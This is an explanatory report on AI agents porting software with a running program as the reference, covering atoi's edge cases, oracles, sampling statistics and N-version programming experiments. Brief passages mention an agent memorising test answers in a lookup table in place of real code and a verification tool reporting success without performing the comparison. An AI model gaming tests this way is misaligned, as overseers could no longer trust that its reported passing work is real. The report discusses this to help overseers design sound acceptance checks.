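# Using an Existing Program as the Specification When AI Agents Rewrite Software

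## What it means to use a working program as the specification

A software specification describes what a program should do in enough detail that one person can build the program from it and another can check the result. Plenty of old software has no specification, or has one that went out of date years ago, but it does have a version that runs. Its owner may want the same program in another language, perhaps because the old language makes memory errors easy or because few programmers still know it. The organisation can now give that job to an AI agent, a model that works over many steps with tools such as a shell, an editor and a compiler. The instruction is, in effect, to make a new program that behaves like the existing one, and agents have carried out such instructions on programs as large as Bun, which runs JavaScript code.

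The old program is the reference implementation, or reference, and its behaviour defines what is correct. The new program is the rewrite. The overseer is the person or organisation that delegates the work and must decide whether to accept it, mostly by giving both programs the same inputs and comparing what they do.

### A number parser on paper and in operation

The small C library function `atoi` turns text into a whole number, so the characters "42" become the number 42. Suppose an overseer asks an agent to port it to Rust, a newer language whose compiler rules out many memory errors.

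The written specification for `atoi` is POSIX's *atoi(3p)*, part of the standard for Unix-like operating systems. It requires the function to return the number if it fits C's `int` type, whose maximum on current machines is 2,147,483,647. For larger numbers, this rule applies: "If the value cannot be represented, the behavior is undefined." Svoboda's *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper* quotes the C standard's definition of undefined behaviour as behaviour on which the standard "imposes no requirements", so a library may return any number, or crash, and still conform. Text with no number in it, such as "abc", is a milder case. According to Linux man-pages' *atoi(3)* (2026), POSIX leaves the return value on error open, and the common C libraries on Linux return 0.

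The running function has no such gaps. A bug report on Sourceware, which hosts the GNU C library, describes how the function handles numbers outside the range of an `int`. It converts the text to a longer integer type, using that type's largest or smallest value if the number doesn't fit, and then cuts the result down to an `int`. On a 64-bit Linux machine, a number too large for the longer type comes back as −1 and one too small comes back as 0. A number that fits the longer type but not `int` loses its upper 32 bits, so "4294967338", which is 2³² + 42, comes back as 42.

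Rust's own number parser behaves in yet another way. It returns an error for any input that is not entirely a valid number within range, and the documentation for *ParseIntError* lists a leading or trailing space among the causes.

| Text | Written specification | C reference (GNU library, 64-bit Linux) | Rust's built-in parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "42" | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| " 42" | 42 | 42 | error |
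| "12abc" | 12 | 12 | error |
| "abc" | value left open | 0 | error |
| "4294967338" | undefined | 42 | error |
| "99999999999999999999" | undefined | −1 | error |
| "-99999999999999999999" | undefined | 0 | error |

If an agent ports `atoi` by calling Rust's parser, the port differs from the reference in six of the seven rows. All six differences are mistakes if the reference is the specification. Under the written specification, the port is wrong about " 42" and "12abc" and arguably fine on "abc", and any behavior is allowed on the rest.

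A written specification assigns to each input *x* a set *S(x)* of acceptable results. For "42" the set has one member, and for "4294967338" it contains every possible result. The draft C++ standard's *General principles* define, where possible, a set of allowable behaviours, and a conforming implementation has to produce one of them. A reference program assigns to each input a single result *R(x)*, which doesn't show how large *S(x)* was or whether it contained *R(x)*. The program returns 42 in both the first and fifth rows, even though that result was a deliberate choice in the first and an accident in the fifth.

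Engineers used existing machines as specifications long before AI. Brooks (1975) describes the practice in *The Mythical Man-Month*, which draws on his experience managing the development of IBM's System/360 computers. The engineers who built the first compatible computers had to match an existing machine, and where its manual was vague, their rule was "Ask the machine!" They wrote a test program, ran it on the old machine, and built the new one to agree. Brooks grants that with this method, experiments settle every question without debate, and the answers are as precise as anyone could want and correct by definition.

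His list of drawbacks is longer. An implementation prescribes too much. It also settles detailed questions that no designer considered, and the resulting behavior can be hard to copy. For example, some machines left rubbish in a register after a multiplication. Those exact contents became part of the definition, and reproducing them could rule out a faster way to multiply. People also lose track of whether the manual or the machine is the standard, and the confusion gets worse if somebody modifies the machine while it is serving as one. The manual Brooks admired most, an appendix by his colleague Gerry Blaauw, listed what the design deliberately left undefined and where two machines might legitimately differ, information that a running program cannot supply.

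### Why the accidents matter

Users can depend on behaviour that a program's designers never intended, so the overseer cannot simply tell the agent to copy the intended behaviour and drop the rest. When IBM set out to make System/360 imitate an older computer, the 1401, Brooks's colleagues found 30 "curios", side effects of supposedly invalid operations, in such wide use that the team had to treat them as part of the definition.

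Google's book on software engineering calls the general form of this Hyrum's law, after the engineer Hyrum Wright. Once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," whatever its owner promised. The book's example is the hash table, a data structure that returns its contents in no guaranteed order. Programmers write code that relies on the order anyway. Some languages therefore shuffle it deliberately, but other programmers then use the shuffling as a source of random numbers, so removing it would break their code too.

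`atoi` has the same problem. The person who filed the Sourceware report thought its handling of oversized numbers was broken, but judged that enough code relied on this behavior to justify changing the manual instead of the function.

Google's engineers drew the law from experience, and it applies only when a program has "a sufficient number of users". A tool with three users may have accidental behaviours that nobody depends on, and copying those is wasted effort. The law also doesn't help identify which behaviours people use. For a popular program, it mainly means that an overseer cannot dismiss a difference just because the documentation never promised the old result.

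### What the agent gets to see

Overseers set this task in three forms, and the agent's sources of information differ a good deal between them.

In one form, the agent reads the original source code. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) uses the term "code-as-spec" for a set-up in which the agent receives a complete, runnable data table written for one web framework, React, and must reproduce it for another, Angular. The React table's behaviour defines what is correct, so the agent should reproduce even its bugs. The number parser is easier to rewrite in this form, because the agent can see the line that cuts a long integer down to a short one and can work out the fifth row of the parser's table without running anything.

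In another form, the agent can run the original program but cannot inspect its code. *SpecFirst* (2026) defines this formally for command-line programs that always give the same output for the same input. The agent gets documentation and an execute-only copy of the program, tries inputs on it, and writes source code that should behave the same way. Two benchmarks take this form, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) and *MirrorCode*, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI says the program, its documentation and some example tests together act as a precise specification. That is true in Brooks's sense, since every question has an exact answer, but somebody has to think of the question. An agent porting `atoi` this way learns how the original handles "4294967338" only if it tries a number that large.

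In the remaining form, the agent gets only the original's tests, a list of inputs with the results they should produce. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many ways in which tests now steer AI-written code, and it distinguishes who proposed each test's input from who or what determined the expected result. A model may invent the inputs while the old program supplies the expected results. Or a person may have written down what the program ought to do, in which case the test carries some of the intent that a bare reference lacks. Either way, the list is finite, so if no test contains an oversized number, the agent can only guess how the program should handle one.

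### The terms of a comparison

The oracle is whatever determines the correct output for a given input. In a rewrite, the oracle is usually the reference program. The harness is the code that runs the reference program and the rewrite on the same inputs and compares their outputs.

In this report, observable behaviour means the outputs, exit codes, files or callbacks that the chosen harness records and compares, and sometimes time and memory as well. *O(P, x)* is what the harness records when program *P* runs on input *x*. The reference *R* and the rewrite *W* agree on *x* when *O(R, x) = O(W, x)*. If they differ, *x* is a divergence. In *SpecFirst*, a submission gets full marks if and only if it matches the original on every input in a test set *T*, so full marks don't establish that it matches on any other input.

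Choosing *O* takes judgement. Epoch AI's harness requires identical text on both of a program's output streams, which would not suit scientific code whose results carry rounding error. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had an agent rebuild CLASS, which cosmologists use to predict patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. The target was agreement within 0.1%, because CLASS agrees about that closely with the other standard program in the field. A data table on a web page produces nothing to record until an application displays it, so Ma and colleagues ran their tests against a demonstration page.

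A divergence is a symptom of a defect, the faulty mechanism behind it, and one defect may cause many divergences. For example, a port of `atoi` that returned 2,147,483,647 for every oversized number would differ from the reference on an unlimited number of inputs because of a single faulty line. A defect may also cause no divergence. If returning 42 for "4294967338" is a fault, then a port that reproduces it has an inherited defect, which comparing the two programs won't reveal because both return 42.

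The acceptance check is the test, proof or review that decides whether a rewrite counts as a success. Agents normally run tests while they work and fix whatever fails, so an overseer wants some held-out inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in that process. Epoch AI points out that an agent that could see every test might store the answers in a table instead of writing a real program. Hiding a test's code is not enough to hold it out. In some of Ma and colleagues' runs, the agent could not read the 222 tests but could run them and see the names of those that failed. In the other runs, the researchers applied the tests only after the agent had finished, so the tests were held out only in those runs.

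Undefined behaviour is a problem for any harness that compares programs, because two correct programs may differ there. One solution is to exclude such inputs from the comparison. Another is to make the new program match the old one, as the LLVM compiler project did in its C library. The library's `atoi` treated numbers above the `int` limit slightly differently from existing libraries, which the standard allows. *make atoi undefined cases match std* (michaelrj, 2022) changed it to match them because this "makes differential fuzzing easier". Differential fuzzing means running two programs on large numbers of generated inputs and investigating every disagreement.

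### Why an overseer would want a reference

The case for using a working program instead of a careful written specification is mostly about labour. Agents write code faster than people can read it, and Yang and colleagues note that organisations already use agents to maintain and extend software over long periods with minimal human oversight. An overseer who cannot read the code needs another basis for accepting it.

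In *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026) places runnable checks between two older options, requirements in ordinary language and formal contracts. Requirements in ordinary language are ambiguous, and no machine can verify them directly. Formal contracts, which state a program's properties as theorems to prove, are precise, but they take a lot of work and few people can write them. When an existing program serves as the reference, the check is to run it and the new program and compare the results, so nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand.

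That last point matters most when the overseer is not an expert. Mishra-Sharma had only a high-level familiarity with the cosmology and could not have written the program himself in any reasonable time. CLASS supplied the answers he could not, and the agent used them to find its own errors as it worked. He argues that on well-defined tasks of this sort, human oversight can be "occasional rather than continuous".

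There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte texts. At ten million calls a second, a harness could run both versions of the number parser on all of them in around a quarter of an hour. But none of those texts contains a number above 9,999, so the test would never cover the cases in the last three rows of the table.

### What may carry over, and what may not

A program has properties besides its output. For each property below, an overseer can ask whether the rewrite preserved it and whether comparing the rewrite with the original would have revealed its loss.

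- Outputs on the inputs in the comparison, which is the only property that a passing harness establishes directly.
- Outputs on all other inputs. For the parser these include nearly every text that exists.
- Side effects and resource use: files, network traffic, memory, time. A port could return the right numbers and take ten times as long over them.
- Resistance to attack. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, and `atoi` may read on into neighbouring memory if the byte is missing. Ordinary Rust code prevents such reads, but an agent can switch off that protection, and on well-formed text the outputs would be the same.
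- Readability and ease of change. Ma and colleagues asked for a reusable library, which is a demand about how the code is organised. Their behavioural tests could not check it, so they inspected the source separately.
- Origin and licence. An agent that reads the source may copy from it, with legal consequences for whoever ships the rewrite. Keeping the source away does not fully settle the matter, because, as Epoch AI points out about the open-source programs in its benchmark, the models have probably seen the code in training.
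- The purpose of the original. If a shop uses the parser to read order quantities, a customer who types 4294967338 by mistake gets 42 items. A faithful port sends the same 42.

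## Theory: what agreement between two programs can show

A tester has to run a program and then decide whether the output is right. Deciding is often harder, and researchers call it the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues reviewed 694 publications on test oracles and related subjects in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, and concluded that the problem gets less attention than other parts of test automation and remains less well solved. Tools can produce millions of test inputs, but without an automatic oracle a person has to check each result.

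Sometimes no person can tell whether a program's output is correct. Elaine Weyuker pointed out that people write some programs "in order to determine the answer in the first place". The cosmology code CLASS is an example, since people run it to get results they don't already know. Davis and Weyuker proposed checking such programs against a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently for the same task, perhaps by another team in another language. The tester runs both and investigates every disagreement. The second program can be simpler and slower than the first, a suggestion Howden traces to a 1982 paper by Weyuker.

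If a program and its pseudo-oracle disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, and a person has to find out which. In a rewrite, the overseer has decided in advance that the reference is right and the rewrite has to change. This is closer to regression testing, which checks that a new version of a program still does what the old one did. As Barr and colleagues point out, regression testing assumes that the old version can serve as an oracle.

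Their survey also defines two ways for an oracle to go wrong. It imagines a ground truth, an ideal judge that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is right according to the ground truth, and complete if it accepts every output that is right. Whether a comparison with `atoi` is sound and complete therefore depends on what the overseer means by "right":

- If right means "what the GNU library does", the comparison is both sound and complete.
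- If right means "what POSIX allows", it is incomplete. It rejects a port that returns 0 for "4294967338", although the standard permits any result.
- If right means "what a shop wants when a customer types 4294967338 by mistake", it is unsound, because it accepts 42.

### Proving that two programs agree

If the overseer wants an exact copy, the ideal evidence would be a proof that the rewrite matches the reference on every input, but no procedure can decide whether two programs match for every pair of programs. Given any program *P*, we can build two others. One prints 0 immediately, and the other runs *P* to the end and then prints 0. These two programs match only if *P* finishes. A procedure that could compare every pair could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

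A proof may still be easy for a particular pair of programs. An overseer can also limit the claim to inputs within a bound. Howden describes bounded exhaustive testing, in which a tool checks every case of a cut-down version of an application, often with a simpler second program as the oracle. Symbolic checks cover many inputs at once by treating the input as an unknown and working out a formula for each program's result along each path through the code. The tool then uses a solver to look for a value that makes the two results differ. If the solver shows that none exists, the programs agree on every input within the bound.

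The choice of bound affects which bugs the proof can catch. For `atoi`, an overseer might limit the proof to texts of up to nine characters. No text that short contains a number outside the range of an `int`, so a port that mishandles every oversized number would pass. A limit of ten characters would include "4294967338", and a limit of 19 would include the first positive numbers that overflow the longer type. A tool can also report success on a proof that never reaches the comparison, as has happened with machine-translated code.

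### What *n* matching outputs establish

Most overseers will run a sample of inputs instead. Let *d* be the divergence rate, the probability that an input drawn at random from some distribution makes the two programs behave differently. One random input shows no divergence with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* independent inputs show none with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If *d* is large, a clean run of *n* inputs would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any *d* that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where (1 − *d*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small *d* this gives

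*d* ≈ ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 200 random inputs with no divergence, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the divergence rate is below about 1.5%. After a million, the limit is about three in a million. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test run in twenty would find no divergence. It isn't the probability that this particular rewrite is good.

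Passing 200 random tests puts only a weak limit on how often a port differs from its reference. A port that differs on one input in a thousand would pass all 200 about 82% of the time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini calculate in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of this kind on the software that can shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

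Even large samples miss rare defects. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study by Adams of problem reports from IBM systems, in which a third of the faults discovered would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A test on one machine will almost certainly miss such faults, although customers running thousands of copies will encounter them.

The formula also requires the test inputs to be independent draws from the mix of inputs that the program will meet in use. The test of all 4.3 billion four-byte texts doesn't meet this requirement for a shop whose customers can type longer texts. The formula would put the divergence rate below one in a billion, but that figure wouldn't apply to the shop, because four-byte texts are too short to contain an oversized number. A tester who picks awkward cases by hand may find more defects than random sampling would, but can't calculate a rate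 from a test that finds no divergences. Even a low rate gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one bad input and will search for it.

Repair causes a different problem. If an agent runs 200 inputs, fixes every divergence and reruns the same 200 until they all match, the final run will be clean whatever the divergence rate is on other inputs. Because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a program as new after each repair and counting only the failure-free trials since then.

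Testing each repair on fresh inputs is much better, but unlimited attempts weaken this test too. If the agent's repairs achieve nothing and the true divergence rate stays at 1.5%, each new batch of 200 inputs still has about a 5% chance of showing no divergence. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one such batch is nearly two in three. An overseer who accepts the program after the first batch without a divergence should therefore either limit the number of attempts or reserve a final batch and use it only once.

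### Why separately written programs fail together

Comparing two programs on a sample of inputs lets the overseer estimate an upper limit on how often they disagree. It doesn't show how often they agree on a wrong answer. To estimate that, the overseer also needs to know how likely the two programs are to go wrong on the same input.

Suppose two teams write programs for the same task without communicating, and each program fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on one input in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this calculation is almost always too optimistic. They wrote for NASA about N-version programming, in which engineers run several versions of a program together and take a majority vote on the output.

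Their model begins with all the programs that people might write for a task. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on *x*. It is also the chance that a randomly produced version fails there, so it measures how difficult the input is. Now pick two versions independently. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives

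P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single version, and its square is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Their result holds even when the two teams work in complete isolation.

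For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and no version ever fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in a thousand. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. Under the model, they both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or one in ten thousand, a hundred times as many. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too, rather than the 0.1% chance it would have if failures were independent.

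The size of the effect varies a lot. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the excess is tiny. In an example invented by Littlewood and colleagues, with five possible inputs and four possible programs, the second version barely helps.

| Example | One version fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, in the model |
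|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, with tails as failure (Eckhardt and Lee) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1% of inputs hard, θ = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Five inputs, four programs (Littlewood and colleagues) | 0.0058 | 0.0000336 | 0.0037 |

Some inputs are hard because the task is hard there or the specification is vague. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a less obvious cause, error masking. Suppose an output is "yes" whenever any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition then shows only if all the others are false, because any true condition makes the output "yes" anyway. If the right output is "no" on a share *p* of inputs, mistakes in both versions can show only on roughly that share, so the versions fail together about 1/*p* times as often as independence predicts, even when the mistakes are unrelated. With *p* = 1%, the factor is a hundred,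 as in the round-number example.

The model describes an average over pairs of programs, so a particular pair may share no failures. Estimating θ for a single input would take many independently written programs, which Littlewood and colleagues considered unrealistic for a new project. AI agents make extra versions much cheaper, though an estimate from them would apply only to the agents and instructions that produced those versions. The model's qualitative prediction has held up. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found far more shared failures among separately written programs than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

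### Using two different methods

If two teams find the same inputs hard, it might help to make them work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Each method of development now has its own difficulty function, θ_A for method A and θ_B for method B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

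The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

Two methods can differ substantially in which inputs are hard for them and still fail together far more often than if their failures were independent. In the earlier example with round numbers, each method could have its own set of hard inputs, making up 1% of the total. If the two sets are identical, the methods fail together on one input in 10,000, as before. If the sets share half their inputs, the rate falls to one in 20,000, which is still fifty times the rate under independence. The methods fail together less often than independent ones only if the sets share less than 1% of their inputs.

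Negative covariance does occur. Bishop reports pairs of faults in programs for a nuclear protection system in which one fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other only a wrong 0, so whenever one program was wrong, the other was right. That was luck, however, and Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think negative covariance between methods is generally unlikely. The mathematics does not show that changing the programming language or the AI model is enough to produce it.

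### A rewrite against its reference

A rewrite is not independent of its reference, because the agent either reads the reference or adjusts the rewrite until the outputs match. Defects inherited from the reference are therefore much more common than the formula for independently written versions would suggest, and an overseer can't find them by comparing the two programs.

The overseer can still draw a useful conclusion. If the rewrite gives a wrong answer on some input, either the reference gives the same wrong answer or the two programs differ. It follows that

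rewrite's failure rate ≤ reference's failure rate + divergence rate.

If two programs agree on every input in a random sample, we can estimate an upper bound on how often they differ. Evidence of how often the reference program is wrong has to come from elsewhere, such as years of use by people who would have complained about errors. Both rates must refer to the same mix of inputs, so a parser's decade of use on tidy log files is little evidence of how well it would handle input from a public website.

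Repair can also make a rewrite worse on some inputs, by the standard of what its users want. Suppose the reference is wrong on one input in a thousand, and an agent working only from the manual writes a draft that is wrong on a different one in a thousand. The harness finds divergences on two inputs in a thousand. If the agent always changes the draft to match the reference, the finished program is wrong wherever the reference is, on one input in a thousand. The draft had been right on those inputs, which are half of the ones that diverged. For example, an agent that first made `atoi` report an error on "4294967338" would make it return 42 after repair.

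Popov and Littlewood analyse a related procedure, back-to-back testing, in which engineers compare versions with each other and fix whichever is at fault. In the worst case, versions that fail on the same input always give the same wrong answer. Testing then removes only the failures that another version's correct answer would have compensated for anyway, and after enough testing the versions fail on exactly the same inputs. If shared failures always produced different wrong answers, the comparison would catch all of them.

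The form of the output affects which of these cases is closer to the truth. When only two outputs are possible, all wrong answers are identical, as Kim, Vouk and McAllister note in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*. Two mistakes can differ in far more ways in a page of text. An overseer who suspects the reference is wrong therefore has reason to compare detailed intermediate results and to read the differences before the agent repairs them. A draft is more useful for this if the agent wrote it without seeing the source, because the agent had less chance to copy the reference's faults, though the draft will probably need more repair.

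### Several rewrites and a vote

An organisation could instead ask for several rewrites, run them all and take the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. If the reference is still running, a vote adds little to a direct comparison with it, but voting could help once the reference is gone.

For an odd number *N* of versions, Eckhardt and Lee calculate the chance that at least *m* = (*N* + 1)/2 of them fail together:

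P_N = E[ Σ C(*N*, *k*) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], summed from *k* = *m* to *N*,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* versions out of *N*. For three versions and the round numbers used earlier, the failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 2.8 in 10,000. That is an improvement by a factor of about 3.6, where independence would promise more than 300. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, measured a gain of similar size when they combined agent-written programs in threes, with average failures falling from 387 to 131 per million tests.

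Adding versions helps, but slowly. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a distribution they considered reasonable, in which a single version fails on two inputs in 10,000 and almost 99% of inputs cause no version to fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if versions failed independently, but it takes seventeen in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

On inputs where θ is above one half, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of possible versions fail on an input, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time with three versions and about 68% with five. An inherited defect is an extreme case because rewrites that faithfully copy one reference all have the same fault. θ is then close to 1, and the vote is unanimous for the wrong answer. Giving every agent the same ambiguous or mistaken instruction can have the same effect.

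Testing two versions with the same suite makes their failures even less independent. Popov and Littlewood show that sharing a randomly chosen suite raises the chance that both versions fail on a given input. The increase is a further variance term, which measures how much suites differ in their power to expose faults. Suppose two agents have made the same mistake, and half of all possible suites would expose it. Both copies of the mistake survive half the time with one shared suite, but a quarter of the time with separate suites. If tests take little effort to run but a lot of effort to write, Popov and Littlewood would run both suites on both versions rather than keep the suites separate.

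### Tests from the model that wrote the rewrite

If a model writes both the new program and its tests, the overseer needs to know how likely the tests are to miss the defects that this model produces. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) apply the same mathematics to the search for faults. They replace the difficulty of an input with the difficulty of a fault, meaning the chance that a given method of checking fails to find it.

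Suppose a model produces two kinds of defect equally often, typing errors and misunderstandings of what the program should do. Its tests miss 10% of the typing errors and 90% of the misunderstandings, or 50% of all defects. If the overseer asks the same model for a second, separate set of tests, 41% of the defects will survive both sets (half of 0.1² + 0.9²), compared with 25% if the two sets missed defects independently. Nearly all of the survivors will be misunderstandings. A different checking method that missed 90% of the typing errors and 10% of the misunderstandings would also miss half of all defects on its own, but combined with the first set of tests it would leave only 9%. The percentages are invented, but the formulas show that repeating a method catches fewer defects than independence would predict, while adding a method with different blind spots can catch more.

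A reference helps here because it can supply the expected results. If the model writes both the code and the expected results, one misunderstanding can produce a wrong program and a test that the program passes. If the reference supplies the expected results, the misunderstanding shows up as a divergence whenever a test input triggers it. But the model may still choose the inputs, and a model that didn't handle oversized numbers in the parser may also leave them out of the tests. An overseer can reduce that risk by drawing inputs from records of real use or from a random generator that the model didn't write.

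## Experiments on independently written versions and the failures they share

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than they would by chance, but how much more often depends on the programs. Measuring the difference requires many people to write the same program. In the early 1980s, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, had their students do this.

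The answer mattered for testing as well as voting, because some engineers wanted to use two versions of a safety-critical program as pseudo-oracles for each other. Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that two earlier experiments checked their programs this way, and so could have missed any mistake that both versions made.

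### Twenty-seven student programs

The students wrote the Launch Interceptor Program, a small anti-missile system that originally came from an aerospace company. It receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor based on fifteen conditions, most of them geometric. For example, one condition is met if at least one set of three consecutive points cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program combines the fifteen results using a table of ANDs and ORs and produces 241 true-or-false values, including the launch decision.

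Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal from the same requirements document, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. They told the students not to discuss the work but let them consult textbooks, as professionals would. Each student received fifteen inputs with the correct outputs for debugging, and the finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because with a shared set, any common fault they exposed would have been fixed in every version.

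The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the gold version's. Since real radar seldom shows anything unusual, Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such inputs corresponded to about twenty years of service.

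Individually the programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, and the average was about 700. (Ron and colleagues give the number of versions that failed as 24, but the original table lists 21.)

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's measured failure rate, *p*₁ to *p*_N, and worked out how often two or more versions should fail on the same input if they failed independently:

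P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*_N)

P₁ = P₀ [ *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*_N/(1 − *p*_N) ]

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

P₀ is the chance that no version fails, and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. Over a million inputs this predicts about 127 coincident failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. On 551 of those inputs exactly two versions failed, and on two inputs eight did. They measured the gap with the statistic

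z = (*K* − *n*P_more) / √(*n*P_more(1 − P_more)),

where *K* is the observed count and *n* the number of tests. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence, and they got 100.51.

Separating the programmers by 3,000 miles did little to prevent shared failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of the same inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

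### The mistakes behind the shared failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Two of the faults confined to a single program were ordinary slips. In one, the programmer typed `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, and the program passed its 200 tests but failed 1,297 of the million tests that followed.

The shared faults were more obscure. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. Because the surrounding code differed, the mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, but the first version failed every time the second did.

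Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the researchers had told everyone to compare numbers using a supplied function that kept only six significant figures, so that small rounding differences wouldn't look like failures. Angles of 3.1410 and 3.1412 radians differ at that precision, but their cosines both round to −1.00000. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but two versions failed together because of it on only eight inputs, so versions with the same fault don't necessarily fail on the same inputs.

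Conversely, when Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined all the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, they found programs that failed together because of apparently different errors. They attribute this to special inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. As an invented example, three points in a line form a triangle of zero area and have no circle passing through them, so one programmer may mishandle them when calculating an area and another when fitting a circle. *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*, which analyzed twenty other redundant programs, likewise attributes coincident failures to both related and unrelated errors. A reviewer who searches two programs for the same bug could therefore find none even though the programs fail together.

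Some faults are also much harder to trigger than others. In *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, Knight (1987) reports a study with Paul Ammann that mapped the inputs on which individual faults cause failure. They varied two coordinates across a grid and held everything else fixed. In the two maps they printed, the faulty program was wrong at every grid point inside the failure region. One region was visible at a grid spacing of 0.2, but the other needed a spacing of 0.000001.

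### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment in a series of papers. They thought the students had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also had a contrasting result from UCLA, where a team had written six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults the team removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

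Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA papers had counted faults and never tested whether failures coincided. The 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and variables, so they considered the six designs practically the same from the start. They also noted that their students' programs failed far less often than the programs in those UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. NASA had since commissioned twenty programs from four universities, using a development method closely related to UCLA's. A group that included Kelly tested those programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

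Knight and Leveson had the better statistical argument. The objection that the student programs were too small is harder to dismiss, and they conceded part of it in their original paper. The programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, whereas many faults in large systems arise where components meet.

Some evidence also supports the critics' view that better testing removes shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 distinct faults in twenty functionally equivalent programs. Fewer than 12% of the faults showed any positive correlation. Most of the shared faults were trivial and would not have survived proper testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson, by contrast, thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment involved an ambiguity.

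Joseph also argued that a multi-version system that uses voting gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make the same error, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted cases where versions failed in different ways. They replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. When a student repeated the votes separately for each of the 241 values, the results did not change.

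### Voting without independence

The students' programs did not fail independently, but voting among them still helped a lot. The reply to the critics gives average failure rates for single versions and groups of three in several experiments, and the table converts these rates to failures per million inputs. The last row comes from the agent experiment by Ron and colleagues.

| Experiment | Versions | One version | Three versions voting | Improvement |
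|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | about 18 times |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| Kelly (100 inputs, possibly chosen to be hard) | 18 | 270,000 | 200,000 | 1.4 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

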